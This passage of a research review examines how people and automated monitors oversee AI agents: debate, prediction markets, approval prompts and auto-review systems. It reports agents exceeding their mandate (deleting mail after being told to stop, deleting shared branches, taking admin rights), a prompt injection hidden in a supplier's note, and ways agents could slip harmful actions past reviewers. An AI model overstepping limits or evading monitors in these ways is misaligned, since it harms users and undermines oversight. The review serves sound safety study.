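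Bad advice did not always succeed. When one of the liars suggested moving the king into the corner, Alex and the other two advisers immediately disliked the idea.

The games are anecdotes more than experiments, since one player's results depend on his skill, the skill of three particular advisers and luck. They also test two abilities at once, because Alex could play well either by foreseeing where each move would lead or by working out who was honest and following that person's advice. He had dozens of moves in each game to learn whom to trust, while an overseer deciding on one irreversible action gets no such practice. Alex also knew that one adviser was on his side. An overseer may have no honest adviser if all of them are copies of the model that proposed the action.

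### Two AIs argue before a judge

In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them, in the hope that each system will expose the other's errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules.

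Participants first chose between a true statement and a false one. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the two statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Judges improved modestly with debate. They started below the 50% that guessing would give, partly because the team had chosen about half of them for holding a mistaken belief about the topic. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the nine-point difference between the final scores with debate and with one adviser could be due to chance. Earlier experiments do support debate over a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports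 that people in one of these experiments often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate on one question helped some participants answer a different question about the same development. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but this result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Participants may have learned who was right about the first question without understanding the subject well enough to answer the second.

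Somebody already knew the answers to all of these questions. One was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and a debater can help a judge answer it by supplying facts. When nobody has tried an action, both debaters may lack the deciding fact, and the judge then learns only which of them argues better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In its two studies of people working with a language model, the more structured forms of help had no overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

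Companies that want to save time may use a weaker, trusted AI as the judge in place of a human overseer. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Each AI judge may therefore need its own test before anyone relies on debate to inform it.

### Votes and markets

When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers by majority vote, the debate raised group accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the debate raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges confer after the debate did not improve accuracy further. A company that already has several overseers could therefore have them read the arguments and vote separately, which is cheaper than holding a meeting. But voting did not help the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study.

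*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes prediction markets in which people and AI traders bet on whether a published result will hold up when someone repeats the study. Each forecast has a very close precedent, because someone has already run the experiment. Choosing among new actions is harder, because a company will take only one of them and never see how the others would have turned out.

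Suppose a company's payments manager is considering two new ways to retry declined charges, and traders bet on whether each would raise collections. The usual approach is to open a market on each option, choose the option with the highest price and cancel the bets on the rest. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in some of these markets, an informed trader can profit by causing the company to choose a worse option.

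| | True chance of raising collections | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 88% |
| Plan B | 80% | 50% |

A trader who knows the true chances would earn little by correcting the price of plan A. Instead, she can push plan A down to 70% and plan B up to 80%. The company then chooses plan B and cancels her losing bets on plan A, while she expects a large profit because she bought plan B at a low price. The manager sees a confident, accurate forecast for plan B but has still chosen the worse plan.

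Researchers have proposed that the company sometimes choose at random, so that every option has some chance of going ahead and traders can always lose money on a false bet. That is acceptable when the options are two harmless ways to retry a payment. But the company would also have to be willing to occasionally take an irreversible action even when the market expected a disaster.

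## What happens when people approve the actions of deployed AI agents

Outside experiments, an overseer usually gets a short prompt that names the agent's next action, and she answers yes or no. She seldom has a debate or a market to consult. Most of the evidence about how people respond to these prompts comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file.

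An approval can fail because the overseer never looked at the request, because she looked but mispredicted what the action would do, or because she approved a setup, such as a standing rule, that allowed more than she realised. There is strong evidence that people often don't look, and in several incidents a permission allowed more than someone intended. There is much less evidence that people look and mispredict, although that failure is the most direct sign of poor foresight.

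### How often people say yes

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users rejected proposals much more often when the agent showed them a plan for a whole piece of work, turning down 39% of those plans. Some presumably just preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users foresaw harm, but it does show that they don't accept everything the agent proposes.

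People also change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since people who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it before their 750th session.

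Watching an agent and interrupting it works less well when an action cannot be undone, because the interruption may come too late. Foreseen harm also seems to be a rare reason for users to interrupt. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not among the common reasons Anthropic lists, though Claude classified the interruptions.

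Approval prompts are only one of the checks people use. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards. A developer who approves a command with little scrutiny may be relying on one of these other checks.

People seem to be less involved in complex tasks, which probably contain more novel actions. Among agents other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic could not see whether those companies reviewed the work later. It estimates that only 0.8% of all actions were irreversible, so most mistakes could have been corrected.

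### Two overseers with the same approval rate

A 97% approval rate does not show whether people judge well. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 would do harm. One overseer reads every request, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless ones. Another reads nothing and rejects 3% at random. Both approve about 97% of requests, but the first stops 90 harmful requests and the second stops about 3.

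| | Reads every request | Rejects 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 10 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Harmless requests approved | 9,702 of 9,900 | 9,603 of 9,900 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.0% |

To tell these two apart, a company must find out which approved requests did harm and which rejected ones would have. To measure foresight, it would also have to ask overseers what they expected each action to do, compare their answers with what happened, and record whether they had seen a similar action before. The time they spend on each prompt is weaker evidence, because a developer who has seen a command a hundred times can judge it properly in a second.

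The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have stopped reading, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or different people may have been using it.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Planting a request that people ought to reject can show whether they are paying attention. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment and did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

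| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed whatever the automated check allowed, they would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

The commands were obviously dangerous, so testers needed little foresight to reject them. Most testers probably approved them without reading them. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The drop suggests fatigue, but each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

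Anthropic recorded what testers decided, not what they thought the command would do. Some may have read the command and assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the result while making the automated check the default. Even if people working on their own projects catch dangerous commands several times as often as the testers did, they would still miss many.

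Developers' accounts of their own habits are consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. A developer can read every line of a finished program and still miss that the agent deleted a file or read a password while writing it, because neither action necessarily leaves a trace in the code.

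Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did in case heavier users both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

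Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 63.6% said they looked harder at unexpected requests, and 76.6% said the same of requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This extra scrutiny is encouraging for novel actions, provided the request looks unusual. It would not help a payments manager whose agent asks to run the usual retry on the morning a large bank replaces its software, because the request would look routine.

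### Reading a request that leaves out the effect

An overseer can read every word of an approval prompt and still not learn what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the report contains the full invoices.

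In one study, 80 volunteers each had to approve or reject 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompts, which differed in how much help they gave.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
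| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people facts that the ordinary prompt left out, so missing information caused more unsafe approvals in this study than poor reasoning from the available facts. The last two prompts contained the same facts, but one also stated the action's effect, while the other left people to work it out. The unsafe approval rate was about 8 percentage points lower when the prompt stated the effect, and the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 20 points lower to 4 points higher.

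When the prompt stated the effect, reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may not have read the statement, or may not have compared it with the user's instructions. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 whether or not the prompt stated the effect. These cases were too few to establish whether stating the effect helps with such violations, but they resemble the multi-step schemes that worry safety researchers most.

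The reviewers only had to understand which data would go where, not predict how an auditor or a bank would react, which would probably be harder. Every statement of the effect was correct. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include incorrect statements to test whether reviewers notice them.

Reports from users suggest that uninformative prompts cause trouble in practice too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a set-up script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These 31 cases are among the best evidence that people given a chance to review an action may be unable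 to foresee its effect. But people don't report the approvals that go well, so the counts don't show how often either problem occurs.

In an interview, one practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action and then watching the agent do something unexpected. This is a clear case of misprediction, but it is only one case. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

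People can miss an agent's mistakes even after seeing the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked work that an agent had done. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to make such checks easier. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, a display that helped people find errors faster also gave them more false confidence.

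Human review can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on sites that included manipulative designs. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

### Approving an action in plain view

People sometimes approve actions nobody asked for, even when they can see exactly what those actions will do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action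 in plain language.

People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Of these people, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. For a second group, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten for people to decide, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group still approved 46.1% of those seven actions.

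A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made a request. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the task. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, though Yan did not test this. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended.

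Poor foresight explains little of this, because the prompts left almost nothing to predict. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, whether or not the person would regret it. A traveller, for example, may be glad to have insurance she did not ask for. If an approval record doesn't include what the overseer expected and wanted, a deliberate choice can look like a failure of judgment.

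### Permissions that reach further than intended

Many users avoid approval prompts by writing a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one. According to Anthropic, 5% of active users had allowed any command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower in practice, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can.

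Some OpenAI staff also give agents broad permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of those who use Codex, the company's coding agent, let it run every command that begins with "python". These figures show how much people permit, but they only suggest that people misunderstand what they are permitting, since a developer may know exactly how broad her rule is and accept the risk to save time.

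Incidents are better evidence of misunderstanding. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. She had relied on an instruction, which an agent may fail to follow, but she needed a control that would block the deletion.

In another case, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent selected branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's automated check now treats such a request as too vague to authorise deleting a batch of shared work.

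Later, someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check blocked it. If a prompt had asked the person to approve the role by name, she would have needed to know what the role allowed, and might reasonably have assumed it matched her request.

The agent can also be wrong about what an action will affect. Anthropic describes agents that mistake a shared resource for one used only for testing. An overseer who asks such an agent whether an action is safe will get a sincere but false answer. The payments manager would face the same problem if her agent mistook the real charges it was retrying for test charges.

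### What replaced the prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic now each offer a second AI system that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In October, it announced that it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps.

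OpenAI illustrates the effect of using a reviewing agent with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a restricted area where Codex needs no permission. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the remaining 720 and rejects 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, so only three actions stop for a person, instead of all 720 as before.

This reviewer approves about 99% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do, which is another reason not to judge overseers by their approval rate. Its record on dangerous requests is more informative. It rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far in trying to help. Trębacz and colleagues also found that it approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This means it rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but not that the users were right to approve them.

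Anthropic's first published tests included 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the automated check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but approved the action because it wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for example from the user's earlier approval of something similar.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the record before the check, so that the agent cannot use them to win approval. This addresses one weakness of MONA, which is that an agent can earn approval by describing its action misleadingly. It does not help when a harmful action looks harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions and makes requests that seem benign.

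Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is much weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because users chose their own mode and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

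Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. Hossain and colleagues would also send people cases that an automated monitor lacks the evidence to decide, and tell them what evidence is missing. Either arrangement would leave overseers with fewer requests and more time for each, which should make them less likely to approve without reading. But a larger share of the requests would be novel, and overseers would have less everyday experience of what the agent's actions do.
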